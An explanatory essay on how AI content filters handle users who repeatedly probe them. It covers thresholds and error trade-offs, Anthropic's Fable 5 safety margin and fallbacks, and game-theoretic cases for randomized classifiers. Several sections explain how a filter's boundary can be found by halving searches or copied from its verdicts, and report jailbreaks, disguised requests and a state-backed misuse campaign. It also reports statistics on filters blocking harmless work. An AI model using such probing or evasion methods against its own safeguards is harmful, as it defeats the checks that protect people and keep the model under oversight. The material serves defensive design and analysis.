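# How AI content filters should respond when users repeatedly test their limits

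## What content filters do and why users test their limits

A content filter, also called a moderation model or safety classifier, is an automated system that decides whether to allow a request to an AI model or the model's answer. Companies that offer chatbots and programming assistants, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), run filters to keep their models from helping with weapons, computer break-ins, abuse and other harms. Filters sometimes block harmless requests and allow harmful ones, and people whose requests are blocked often reword them and try again. Some go further and probe the filter, which means sending varied requests to learn which ones it allows.

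### Where a filter sits

The simplest place for a filter is in front of the model, where it reads a request before the model begins to answer. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents one such filter, lists what a service can do with the result: allow the request, block it, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it. A filter can also read what the model writes. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, checks both requests and answers by default.

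Filters that check the request and the answer separately can miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tried a single filter that reads the answer together with the request, a batch of words at a time as the model produces them. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in this filter over 226,000 attempts, about half the rate for the older pair of separate filters, in which they found 13 over 695,000 attempts.

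Filters can also work inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it produces an answer, and a small classifier can learn to recognise harmful requests from those numbers. This takes very little extra compute, since the model has to compute the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built such classifiers, called probes, for its Gemini model. Companies also combine different types of filter. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which an activation classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate stage.

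Content filters are separate from the model's own refusals. Developers also train the model to decline dangerous requests, and that training affects everything the model writes. A filter has its own training data and settings, so a company can replace it without changing the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company trained a new classifier within weeks of outside researchers reporting a way past the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model. The two layers also need to be measured separately. In the system card (the safety document published with a model) for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reports how often the model alone gives forbidden answers and expects lower rates in real use, where the other layers also operate.

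Kramár and colleagues turned to filters because current training alone does not make refusals robust enough against determined users. But training can teach a model to answer part of a request, while a filter typically only allows or blocks it. OpenAI argues in its GPT-5 system card that a choice between full compliance and refusal works poorly for biology and computer security, where a general explanation may be safe but detailed instructions are not, so it trained GPT-5 to give only the safe part. The closest a filter comes to this is a fallback, which sends the blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

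Some filters are stateless and judge each message alone, while stateful filters also use earlier messages from the conversation or account. Some misuse can only be detected with that context. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports on a tool that looks for misuse spread across many requests. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Claude assess the whole conversation after each of its answers. This caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. The stronger classifier also makes mistakes, so the share of actual misuse caught may differ from 78%.

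### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most filters score a text before deciding whether to block it. OpenAI's moderation service returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, according to Microsoft's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*. A higher number means more confidence that the text breaks the rules, though it is not a probability. Azure's filter sorts text into four levels of severity and by default blocks anything rated "medium" or higher. A filter's threshold is the score above which it blocks text. The scores and threshold together determine the decision boundary, which divides possible requests into those the filter allows and those it blocks.

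A false positive is a harmless request that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it allows. For a given filter, moving the threshold buys fewer of one with more of the other. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter performs like this:

| Threshold | Harmful requests allowed (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
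| 0.3 | 3 | 495 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 99 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 stops seven more harmful requests but also blocks 396 more harmless ones. Even at 0.5, where the filter wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless requests, it blocks more harmless requests (99) than harmful ones (90), because harmful requests are rare.

Real error rates can be much worse. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a widely available filter from Meta, and found that it flagged 85% of one set of violations while wrongly blocking 9% of acceptable material. On the imaginary traffic above, those rates would mean 85 correct blocks and 891 mistaken ones. The same filter caught only 54% of attempts to hijack AI agents that use software tools, and wrongly blocked 10% of acceptable material. A filter's error rates on one kind of content are therefore a poor guide to its error rates on another.

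*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) compares two rules for setting a filter's blocking threshold. One picks the threshold with the best overall balance between catching harmful text and passing harmless text. The other uses the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the filter catches all of them, but a single harmful example with an unusually low score then lowers the threshold for everyone. Cunningham and colleagues instead started by fixing the share of ordinary conversations they were willing to block (0.1%), then measured how well the filter performed. Kramár and colleagues weighted the errors, counting blocked everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a blocked harmless question about computer security.

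Those weights determine who bears the filter's mistakes. The classifier that Kramár and colleagues chose for further study blocked 0.7% of everyday requests but 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, and it still missed 8.6% of short, direct attacks. A filter for nuclear weapons questions that Anthropic tested on synthetic conversations caught 94.8% of the harmful ones with no false positives, but easy test sets can hide the trade-off between missed attacks and false positives.

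A better filter can block fewer harmless requests without letting many more harmful ones through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten and retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% and still generally caught the requests the company wanted to stop. Many of the earlier fallbacks came from a deliberate safety margin, in which the filter blocked probably harmless requests so that small errors would not let harmful ones through. Companies under pressure also make their filters stricter. OpenAI says that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of earlier models, and accepts that they can get in the way of harmless users.

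### Who probes

Some people are merely curious. They want to see where the edge is and have no use for whatever lies beyond it.

Other users test a filter because it wrongly blocked them and they still want an answer. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer angrily describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for easy security improvements to the engineer's own product. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic offers exemptions, but by this account applicants must submit identity documents and wait several business days, whereas rewording a request takes a few seconds. Users sometimes get advice to experiment from help pages, too. On Microsoft's question-and-answer site (2026), a reply to a customer with false positives suggests setting up a new filter at the lowest threshold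 to isolate the cause.

Researchers and auditors test filters as part of their job. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit ways past Fable 5's cyber safeguards through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. Auditors look for unfairness as well as ways past a filter. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* mentions a study covering more than 1,200 identity groups, which found that safety filters treated marginalised groups systematically differently. Finding such differences probably requires sending many similar requests.

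Other users want help causing harm. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers, probably backed by a state, used Claude Code to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. Such users look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past an AI system's safeguards. The most valuable kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful requests.

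Any of these groups can use automated programs to probe filters without pause. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of its own GPT-5.6 safeguards. An attacker with a smaller budget can run the same kind of search.

A filter can have trouble telling these users apart because their first few messages can look alike. A pharmacist whose question about overdoses is blocked will probably reword it and explain why she is asking, but a poisoner might do the same. Anthropic makes the same point about biology, where skilled malicious actors present dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Seeing more of the conversation helps only somewhat. Kramár and colleagues built security conversations in which an attack develops slowly, along with harmless ones that resemble them. Gemini 2.5 Flash,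 used as a filter, blocked 19.7% of the harmless conversations and missed 13.5% of the attacks.

### What each verdict gives away

Whatever the motive, anyone who can see whether a request got through learns something about the decision boundary, and this can happen quickly. Suppose a toy filter takes a single number between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above a hidden limit of 0.7. The user tries 0.5, and the filter allows it, so the limit lies between 0.5 and 1. The user then tries the midpoint, 0.75, and the filter blocks it, so the limit lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The next midpoint, 0.625, gets through, so the limit lies between 0.625 and 0.75.

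Each answer from the filter halves the range in which its limit could lie, so ten answers narrow the range to 1/1,024 of its original width, and twenty to less than a millionth. Working out a filter's rule this way, or enough of it to get past the filter, is called reverse engineering. It takes no cleverness and works even when the filter is functioning correctly.

Real services often reveal more than whether a request was blocked. When Azure blocks a request, its error message includes the category of harm that triggered the filter, which helps honest developers find the problem but also helps anyone trying to find the filter's limits. Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and intends the fallback to be visible to the user.

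Language is much harder to search than a number, though, because requests vary in topic, detail, stated purpose, tone and many other ways at once. There is no midpoint between two sentences for a user to test. Changing one word can shift the score for reasons the user cannot see, and the result for one request is little help in predicting the result for requests worded quite differently. A message that gets through must also still ask for the harmful thing, and the answer must be good enough to use. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks of the type that beat their earlier filters also reduced the model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions, from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

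But an attacker needs to find only one gap and doesn't have to map the whole surface. How long that takes depends heavily on the filter and on what counts as a gap. Researchers measured the effort of such searches on spam filters long before today's AI models existed. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours against the company's newest filter system for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one high-risk weakness, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to most of a set of target questions. Kramár and colleagues set a lower bar for cyberattack requests. They had another model disguise each request once, and 42% of the disguised requests got past the classifier they chose. The ten-question search is a poor guide to Anthropic's result but a passable one to Kramár and colleagues' result.

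### Four ways to respond

The halving search works because the toy filter always gives the same result for the same request, doesn't count attempts and always shows its result. A service can keep all three properties, however often the user tries. It can randomize some decisions so that a single result is less informative. It can escalate, responding more strictly as suspicious attempts accumulate, from closer scrutiny to account suspension. Or it can hide that a filter acted, so that the user cannot tell a blocked request from one the model answered badly.

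Each choice affects several interests. The filter exists to prevent harm, and it prevents less if anyone can find its boundary in an afternoon. Honest users need to get their work done, and they may well be most of the people a filter stops, as the arithmetic of rare harms showed. They also have a claim to the same treatment as anyone else who asks the same question. Consistency is already difficult, since toxicity scores from the same service have varied significantly over time, according to the Google survey that Help Net Security covers. Users also have an interest in being told the truth about what happened to their request. The survey cites research in which giving reasons made moderation more consistent and gave people a better basis for contesting a decision, but those reasons are also available to anyone probing the filter.

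## The case for answering the same request the same way

Persistent users will probably find a filter's limit, so a company does better to set it where finding it does no harm, and to apply it to everyone in the same way. Suppose that requests to the toy filter become harmful at 0.7. If the filter blocks only requests above 0.7, a user who finds the limit is right next to the harmful requests, and a small mistake by the filter lets one through. If it blocks everything above 0.5, a user who finds the limit learns only how to get a harmless answer.

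Anthropic accepted part of this argument in June 2026, when it replaced a hidden restriction on Fable 5 with a visible fallback. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company wrote in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. It added that making them robust takes time. A company that wants a predictable filter therefore has to either make it precise from the start or block more than it needs to.

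### What a fixed answer is good for

Honest users can learn a fixed rule and plan around it. A toxicologist who knows that a service always declines questions about nerve agents can take those questions elsewhere and use the service for the rest of her work. If the answer changed from day to day, she would have to keep asking, and her repeated requests would look just like attempts to test the filter's limits.

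A fixed rule also treats like cases alike. If two students send the same question and the filter randomly answers only one of them, the company owes the other a better explanation than chance.

Consistent mistakes are also easier to fix. The news report *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes how Fable 5 sessions run by Mike Famulare, a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, switched to a weaker model at the first message. Because this happened in nearly every session, Famulare could show that it happened even when the whole message was "hello!" and the model had read no files. That would have been much harder to show if the switch had happened only occasionally.

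That advantage lasts only until the company changes the filter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, but got a normal answer soon afterwards. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic had fixed an error or the unchanged filter had given a different result. Dated notices of changes would settle such questions, and Anthropic has begun to provide some. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists an update to the biology classifier on 6 August 2026.

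If a filter always answers the same request the same way, a user gains nothing by resending a blocked message. If the filter instead let a certain harmful request through one time in ten, at random, a user who sent it ten times would have a 65% chance of getting it through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The weakness of a consistent filter is that a harmful request that gets through once will get through every time, for anyone who learns of it, until the company repairs the filter.

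### Same words and same meaning

A filter with no randomness gives the same input the same verdict, but the input is often more than the user's message. According to Anthropic, the checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including its memory of the user, search results and files, so two people who type the same words can get different verdicts. Most people could presumably greet Fable 5 without setting off the filter, so something other than the word "hello" may have triggered it in Famulare's sessions.

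Giving the same verdict to requests that mean the same thing is much harder. A filter can always treat identical text the same way and still block one wording of a question while allowing another. The argument depends on consistency across wordings, because most people whose requests are blocked will reword them rather than send exactly the same text again. The classifier of Kramár and colleagues missed 42% of disguised attack requests, which shows how far even a good filter can be from treating requests with the same meaning alike.

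Honest users can also benefit from rewording a blocked request. On its help page, Anthropic tells people who want to return to Fable 5 after a block that editing the earlier message "often helps". The edit may remove the part that caused the block, in which case the request itself has changed. But if changing the wording alone is enough, a predictable filter makes persistence useless only for exact repeats.

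### Seven verdicts on one sentence

Different companies' filters also disagree. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) measured how much in *Model-Dependent Moderation* by giving the same sentences to seven systems that can detect hate speech. They tested moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API (which scores text for toxicity), and four general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

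The researchers built their sentences from a template. Each began with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 groups of people and a hateful phrase, and most ended with a call to exclude or harm the group. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, with the same phrases for every group. The researchers also used nearly 380,000 positive and neutral sentences to test for false positives.

The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' scores was above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

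Different scores don't always mean different verdicts, because the systems use different thresholds. Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral's service flags text scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's flags text above roughly 0.40, so a score of 0.5 means "hateful" from OpenAI and "acceptable" from Mistral. Neither company had documented its threshold, but the researchers worked both out from the scores and verdicts, which suggests that a company shouldn't count on its threshold staying secret.

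Some of the disagreements are too large for thresholds to explain. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to friendly sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03 on average. Mistral's service seems to react to the name of the group, and OpenAI's to what the sentence says about it. Either rule could be defensible, but a user who has learned one will wrongly predict how the other service responds.

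The study also found that individual systems treated groups unevenly. Mistral Large, for example, started flagging sentences about Christians at a score of around 0.4 and sentences about Asians at around 0.5. The two moderation services applied one threshold to every group but scored the same phrase differently depending on the group it was about. A company can apply its threshold consistently and still treat groups unfairly if the scores are biased.

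This evidence comes from template sentences in English and from models that companies have since replaced. Fasching and Lelkes compared systems with each other and did not test whether any one system changes its verdict when a user repeats or rewords a request. Their results therefore show that learning one company's rule does little to help a user predict another's, but they do not show how consistently each company applies its own rule.

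### How a safety margin works

The safety margin around Fable 5's cybersecurity filter is the best-documented attempt to put a limit where users can find it without doing harm. In its June 2026 post on redeploying the model, Anthropic places requests on a spectrum from plainly benign work to plainly harmful work, such as building a chain of software exploits. In between are ambiguous requests, such as looking for security flaws, which both defenders and attackers do.

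Without a margin, a filter would start blocking at the point where requests become ambiguous. The margin moves that point towards the benign end, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Fable 5 is the same model that the company gives to selected partners as Mythos 5. Anthropic rates it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the best human experts. The company wanted to release the model's other abilities widely, so it accepted that the filters would block many more harmless requests.

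In the toy filter, harm starts at 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, so a request that is only just harmful gets through if the filter scores it at least 0.2 too low. The worst request, at 1.0, gets through only if its score is at least 0.5 too low. In general, a request whose true position is *h* passes a threshold *t* when the filter underestimates it by *h* − *t* or more, so lowering *t* by 0.1 means that every harmful request needs an error 0.1 larger to get through. This protects well against small errors, but a clever disguise works by making the error large, and a margin of 0.2 would not stop an error of 0.6.

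Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far past the margin they reach:

- A minor jailbreak gets a blocked request through, but the request lies within the margin, or at worst among the ambiguous ones.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak reaches the harmful end of the line, but only for some specific behaviour, which limits what an attacker can do with it.
- A universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of harmful behaviours.

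If a filter has a wide safety margin, most jailbreaks should be minor, since someone who gets slightly past the filter finds little of use. Anthropic classified all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor.

A harmless breach can still be disruptive. In one case, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, and the US government responded on 12 June by placing export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls stayed in force until 30 June. The company's own tests found that several weaker models already on sale could produce the same results, but it still retrained the filter to block the technique.

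If Anthropic is right, the safety margin worked, because the researchers got past the filter and found nothing dangerous. But outsiders can't easily tell a breach of the margin from a breach of the limit that matters, and officials had to decide before anyone had agreed on how to distinguish them. A safety margin protects a company's reputation only if other people know where the margin ends. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale to help tell the two kinds of breach apart.

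### A rule that users can read

Shortly after restoring access in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories it trains the filter to sort cybersecurity requests into. In the table, "dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, developing malware | Block everything |
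| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying how a piece of malware works | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

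Publishing this list does the company little harm. Knowing that Fable 5 won't help with ransomware doesn't make anyone better at writing it, and the list reveals neither the threshold nor which wordings score low. If the filter stops a programmer's debugging session, the programmer can see from the list that the filter has probably made a mistake and that a complaint is worthwhile.

The list is least useful in the third row, where most of the uncertainty lies. This category largely overlaps with the safety margin, so a user who knows a request falls in this category still doesn't know whether Fable 5 will answer it. Whether a search for security flaws is low-risk or high-risk also depends on what other models could have found. The user can hardly know this in advance, and it changes whenever another company releases a better model.

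The second row raises a different problem. Anthropic says that a legitimate penetration test differs from a crime in who is doing it and with whose permission, and the text of a request can't prove either. A filter that reads only text therefore has to give the security tester and the criminal the same answer, even though their cases differ. One possible solution is to keep the rule fixed but add verified identity as an input. Anthropic does this for defensive security work on its Opus models, the less capable line that Fable 5 falls back to.

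### One answer for everyone who might ask

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, argues more generally for deciding by rule. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message. Since Claude cannot tell them apart, its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices", and the right answer is the one that works best for the whole group.

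Suppose that *k* of the 1,000 senders mean harm. An answer gives each honest sender a benefit *b* and lets each malicious sender do additional harm *d*. Answering is worthwhile when (1,000 − *k*) × *b* is greater than *k* × *d*. With one malicious sender, refusing is the better policy only if the harm is more than 999 times the benefit.

Anthropic writes that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others. It considers other tasks fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer would help them so little. Anthropic is discussing the model's own answers, not separate filters, but the reasoning fits a filter at least as well, since a filter applies one rule to a vast number of messages.

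The same reasoning gives a company a good reason to treat two wordings differently. In Anthropic's example, a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix comes mostly from people who are curious or want to stay safe. A demand for detailed instructions for mixing them comes from a different group of people, so Claude should be more hesitant about it.

Once people learn that an innocent wording gets an answer, those who used to ask bluntly will switch to it. A policy for answering that wording therefore has to suit everyone who will use it after the switch. The safest approach is to judge the answer instead of the question, and to give the innocent wording only what would also be acceptable to give the blunt askers. This sets the limit at a point where users can find it without causing harm.

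### What a wide margin costs

The main objection to this is that a wide margin blocks a lot of harmless work. Examples from Fable 5's first days include the greeting and the question about protein. The margin also affected programmers. *False Positives*, a news report, states that after the model returned in July, asking it to check source code for unused lines was enough to trigger a switch to the weaker model.

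At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. A session may be one question or a day of programming, and it counts once however many of its requests fell back. The figure also includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it is not a false positive rate.

It also doesn't give the share of users affected. If fallbacks had occurred at random in 5% of sessions, someone with 20 sessions would have had a 64% chance of at least one. But they weren't random. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to fall back on most questions about biology and chemistry, so a biologist could expect fallbacks all day while a novelist could expect none.

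Outside testers found that Claude Fable 5's refusals were concentrated in certain subjects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in one broad set of tests, refusals on about 35% in a test of long, complex tasks, and refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions at the testing company Vals AI. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a wrong answer, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

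A small independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 harmless exam questions to the model in June 2026. The filter blocked 43 of them (36%), but that rate mostly reflects which subjects the tester chose. The filter blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics or the 15 on computer security, but it blocked all 15 on high-school biology. It blocked only 11 of 15 on virology, a much more dangerous subject, although with so few questions the difference may be chance.

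Defenders of the margin can reply that a fallback is much milder than a refusal. In Anthropic's apps, the system sends the blocked request to an Opus model, tells the user, and labels the answer with that model's name. Users can also turn off the switching and edit their message instead. The fallback would have done little harm with the exam questions, since Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 when the tester gave them to it directly.

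The reply is weaker for people who need the stronger model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites Anthropic's published comparison of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity filter intervened on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Software that uses the model through Anthropic's programming interface also has no automatic fallback, so unless the developer has set one up, a false positive results in a refusal.

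Anthropic charges for certain refusals, including those by its biology filter, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. This fits the predictable approach well because it makes every probe cost money without anyone having to guess who is probing. Biologists whose requests are wrongly blocked are charged too, but Anthropic limits the charge to the categories in which it says false positives are rarest.

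A filter's safety margin can narrow over time. Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by 85% in August 2026, though it acknowledges that the filter blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back. Better training can prevent fallbacks on a student's question about protein, but it helps virologists much less, because their honest requests may be the same ones a weapons maker would send.

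Whether a wide margin is worth the harmless requests it blocks depends on how serious the harm it guards against is. If one success could kill a great many people, and most of those blocked still get a decent answer from another model, weighing the effects across all thousand senders favours a wide margin. The same weighing would favour almost no margin for a filter against insults.

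## The case for making a filter's answers random

Supporters of random filters want to fix the main weakness of consistent ones, which is that a successful jailbreak keeps working. If the filter's rule varies, a jailbreak that worked in the morning may fail in the afternoon, and what a user learned from one answer may not apply to the next.

Guards already randomize their patrols. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) mentions patrol schedules based on game theory at the Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport. In the game behind these schedules, the attacker may know how often guards visit each place, but not where they are today, and chooses a single target. Much of the argument about random filters depends on the difference between this attacker and a user probing a content filter, who can usually try again a few seconds later and often faces no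 penalty for a blocked message.

### Three kinds of randomness

A company can train several classifiers and pick one at random for each message. A request then gets through reliably only if every classifier would allow it.

The company can also keep a single classifier and add noise, either to the request before scoring it or to the threshold. If the toy filter draws a new threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 for every message, with all values equally likely, it blocks a request at 0.65 a quarter of the time and lets through a request at 0.75 a quarter of the time. A single answer can therefore send the halving search in the wrong direction. But harm starts at 0.7, so a fixed threshold there would classify both requests correctly. The company could move the whole range below 0.7 to keep the harmful requests out, but then the protection would come from the safety margin, and the noise would only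 affect which harmless requests are blocked.

Finally, language models' answers vary, although nobody planned this as a defence. A model picks its words partly by chance, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A filter's verdicts can vary in the same way if the filter is itself a language model that writes them out.

### What a defender can learn, an attacker can copy

The best-known theoretical case for picking among classifiers at random comes from Vorobeychik and Li's *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (2014). They first prove that if a filter is fixed, an attacker can efficiently reverse engineer any rule that a defender can efficiently learn.

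The defender chooses a rule from a class of possible rules, such as all the ways of weighting the words in an email. The class is "efficiently learnable" if an algorithm can find a rule almost as good as the best one in the class, using data and computing time that grow only moderately (as a polynomial) when the defender asks for more accuracy.

In the proof, the defender trains the filter on messages that people have labelled as good or bad. The attacker collects messages that the finished filter has classified, uses its answers as labels, and runs the same algorithm to train a copy. The attacker's task is easier because one rule in the class, the filter itself, reproduces the filter's answers perfectly, while there may be no rule that perfectly separates good messages from bad ones. With enough examples, the attacker can therefore bring the copy's error as close to zero as they like.

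Vorobeychik and Li tested this on spam filters trained on emails from the energy company Enron, using two standard learning methods. The results largely matched the theory, especially for the more effective method.

The theorem has two limitations. It measures the copy's error over ordinary messages, and a copy that agrees with the filter on 99.9% of those can still be wrong about the rare disguised requests that an attacker cares about. It also assumes the filter is provably learnable, which nobody has shown for the large neural networks in today's filters. Still, it extends Lowd and Meek's earlier work on simpler filters, and it gives a company little reason to hope that a fixed rule will stay hidden from anyone who collects enough verdicts.

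A filter that switches at random between two classifiers is harder to copy. An attacker's copy can match the filter wherever the classifiers agree, but on other messages it can do no better than follow the classifier the defender uses more often. It will then be wrong whenever the defender uses the other. If the two disagree on a share *D* of messages and the defender uses one of them with probability *p*, the best copy's error rate is *D* times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. This is largest, at *D*/2, when *p* is one half.

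### When mixing two classifiers pays

Randomizing reduces accuracy if one classifier is better than the other, because some messages then go to the worse one. Vorobeychik and Li weigh this loss against the benefit of resisting reverse engineering. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the classifiers' error rates, with *e*₂ the smaller, and let *p* be the probability of using the worse classifier. The defender's own error rate is then *pe*₁ + (1 − *p*)*e*₂. The defender gives weight *b*, between 0 and 1, to resisting reverse engineering and weight 1 − *b* to accuracy.

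There is no point in using the worse classifier more than half the time, since that makes the filter both less accurate and easier to copy. Up to one half, each increase in *p* adds to the attacker's error at the rate *D* and to the defender's error at the rate *e*₁ − *e*₂. Both rates are constant, so if the first increase is worth making, all of them are, up to the even split. The defender should therefore randomize evenly if

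*bD* > (1 − *b*)(*e*₁ − *e*₂)

and should otherwise always use the better classifier. (If the two sides are equal, any *p* up to one half is equally good.)

Suppose the classifiers make errors on 5% and 3% of messages and disagree on 6%. A defender who cares equally about accuracy and secrecy (*b* = 0.5) compares 0.03 with 0.01 and randomizes. With *b* = 0.2, the comparison is 0.012 with 0.016, so the defender uses the better classifier. The defender randomizes only when *b* is above 0.25. Randomizing raises the defender's own error rate from 3% to 4%, but it makes the attacker's copy wrong on 3% of messages instead of almost none.

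Vorobeychik and Li found this all-or-nothing result surprising. In other security schemes that use randomness, the defender shifts gradually towards the better option as its lead grows.

The benefit also depends on the two classifiers being different. In their experiments, Vorobeychik and Li gave each classifier half the clues in the emails and used the two classifiers equally often. This made the filter noticeably harder to copy when the classifiers had little training data. With more data, the classifiers became more alike and the advantage faded.

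### Targeted and indiscriminate attacks

Attackers copy a classifier in order to get past it, so Vorobeychik and Li also modelled the attacks themselves. In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for one input that gets past one particular classifier. If the defender uses that classifier, the attack always succeeds. If the defender uses the other, the attack succeeds only if the two agree, which has probability 1 − *D*.

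The attacker will target the classifier that the defender uses more often. If the defender uses it with probability *p*, and the other classifier catches the attacker's input with probability *D*, the attack succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *D*), or 1 − (1 − *p*)*D*. The defender minimises this by using each classifier half the time. The classifiers' ordinary error rates don't affect this choice, because a targeted attacker always finds an input that the chosen classifier gets wrong.

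Randomizing evenly between the two classifiers works best here, but it helps only slightly. The attacker succeeds with probability 1 − *D*/2, so with *D* = 0.06, randomizing lowers the success rate only from 100% to 97%. More accurate classifiers leave less room for improvement, because two classifiers can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so *D* can't exceed the sum of their error rates, *e*₁ + *e*₂. To bring a targeted attacker's success rate down to 75%, the defender would need *D* = 0.5, which requires two classifiers that are wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. Vorobeychik and Li call such a strategy "clearly unreasonable in practice".

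The 97% figure assumes that the classifiers disagree about the attacker's input as often as they disagree about ordinary messages. But a request tuned to fool one classifier is unusual, and a second classifier built on different principles might catch it far more often. Even if the second one caught it every time, half of all attempts would still succeed. A company with two such classifiers would do better to run both and block anything either one flags, if it can accept the extra computing and false positives. An attacker who finds wording that fools both classifiers will still succeed every time.

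Indiscriminate attacks, such as bulk spam, affect a broad range of inputs. In the simplest model, tampering succeeds on the same share of messages whichever classifier the defender uses. The more accurate classifier does better on the rest, so randomizing usually just adds errors. One exception is when the more accurate classifier is also easier to tamper with, because a mixture can then draw the attack towards the other one. Vorobeychik and Li expect both classifiers to be about equally easy to tamper with in practice.

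Someone looking for a wording that gets one dangerous answer out of a chatbot is much closer to the targeted attacker. According to the theory, then, filters should use randomness in the case that worries AI companies most, but they would gain very little from it.

### Games in which both sides adapt

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) makes a stronger case. It lets the defender choose from every possible classifier, not just two. The defender doesn't know whether a user is an attacker or an ordinary person. The attacker chooses an attack, earns a reward that depends on how ambitious the attack is, and takes a fixed penalty if the defender detects it. The defender loses what the attacker gains and is also penalized for false alarms.

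They found that the defender must randomize. Intuitively, if the threshold is fixed, the attacker's best move is to stay just below it. The defender would then want to lower the threshold a little, the attacker would follow, and neither side would ever settle. Only an unpredictable threshold allows an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

In their equilibrium, the defender should choose its threshold at random on the scale of the attacker's reward, which for a content filter would mean judging how much an answer would help someone do harm. Suppose that a more ambitious attack raises the reward from 4 to 5 and that detection lowers the attacker's payoff by 10. The risk of detection then has to rise by 10 percentage points to cancel the gain, so the defender sets the threshold between those two attacks a tenth of the time.

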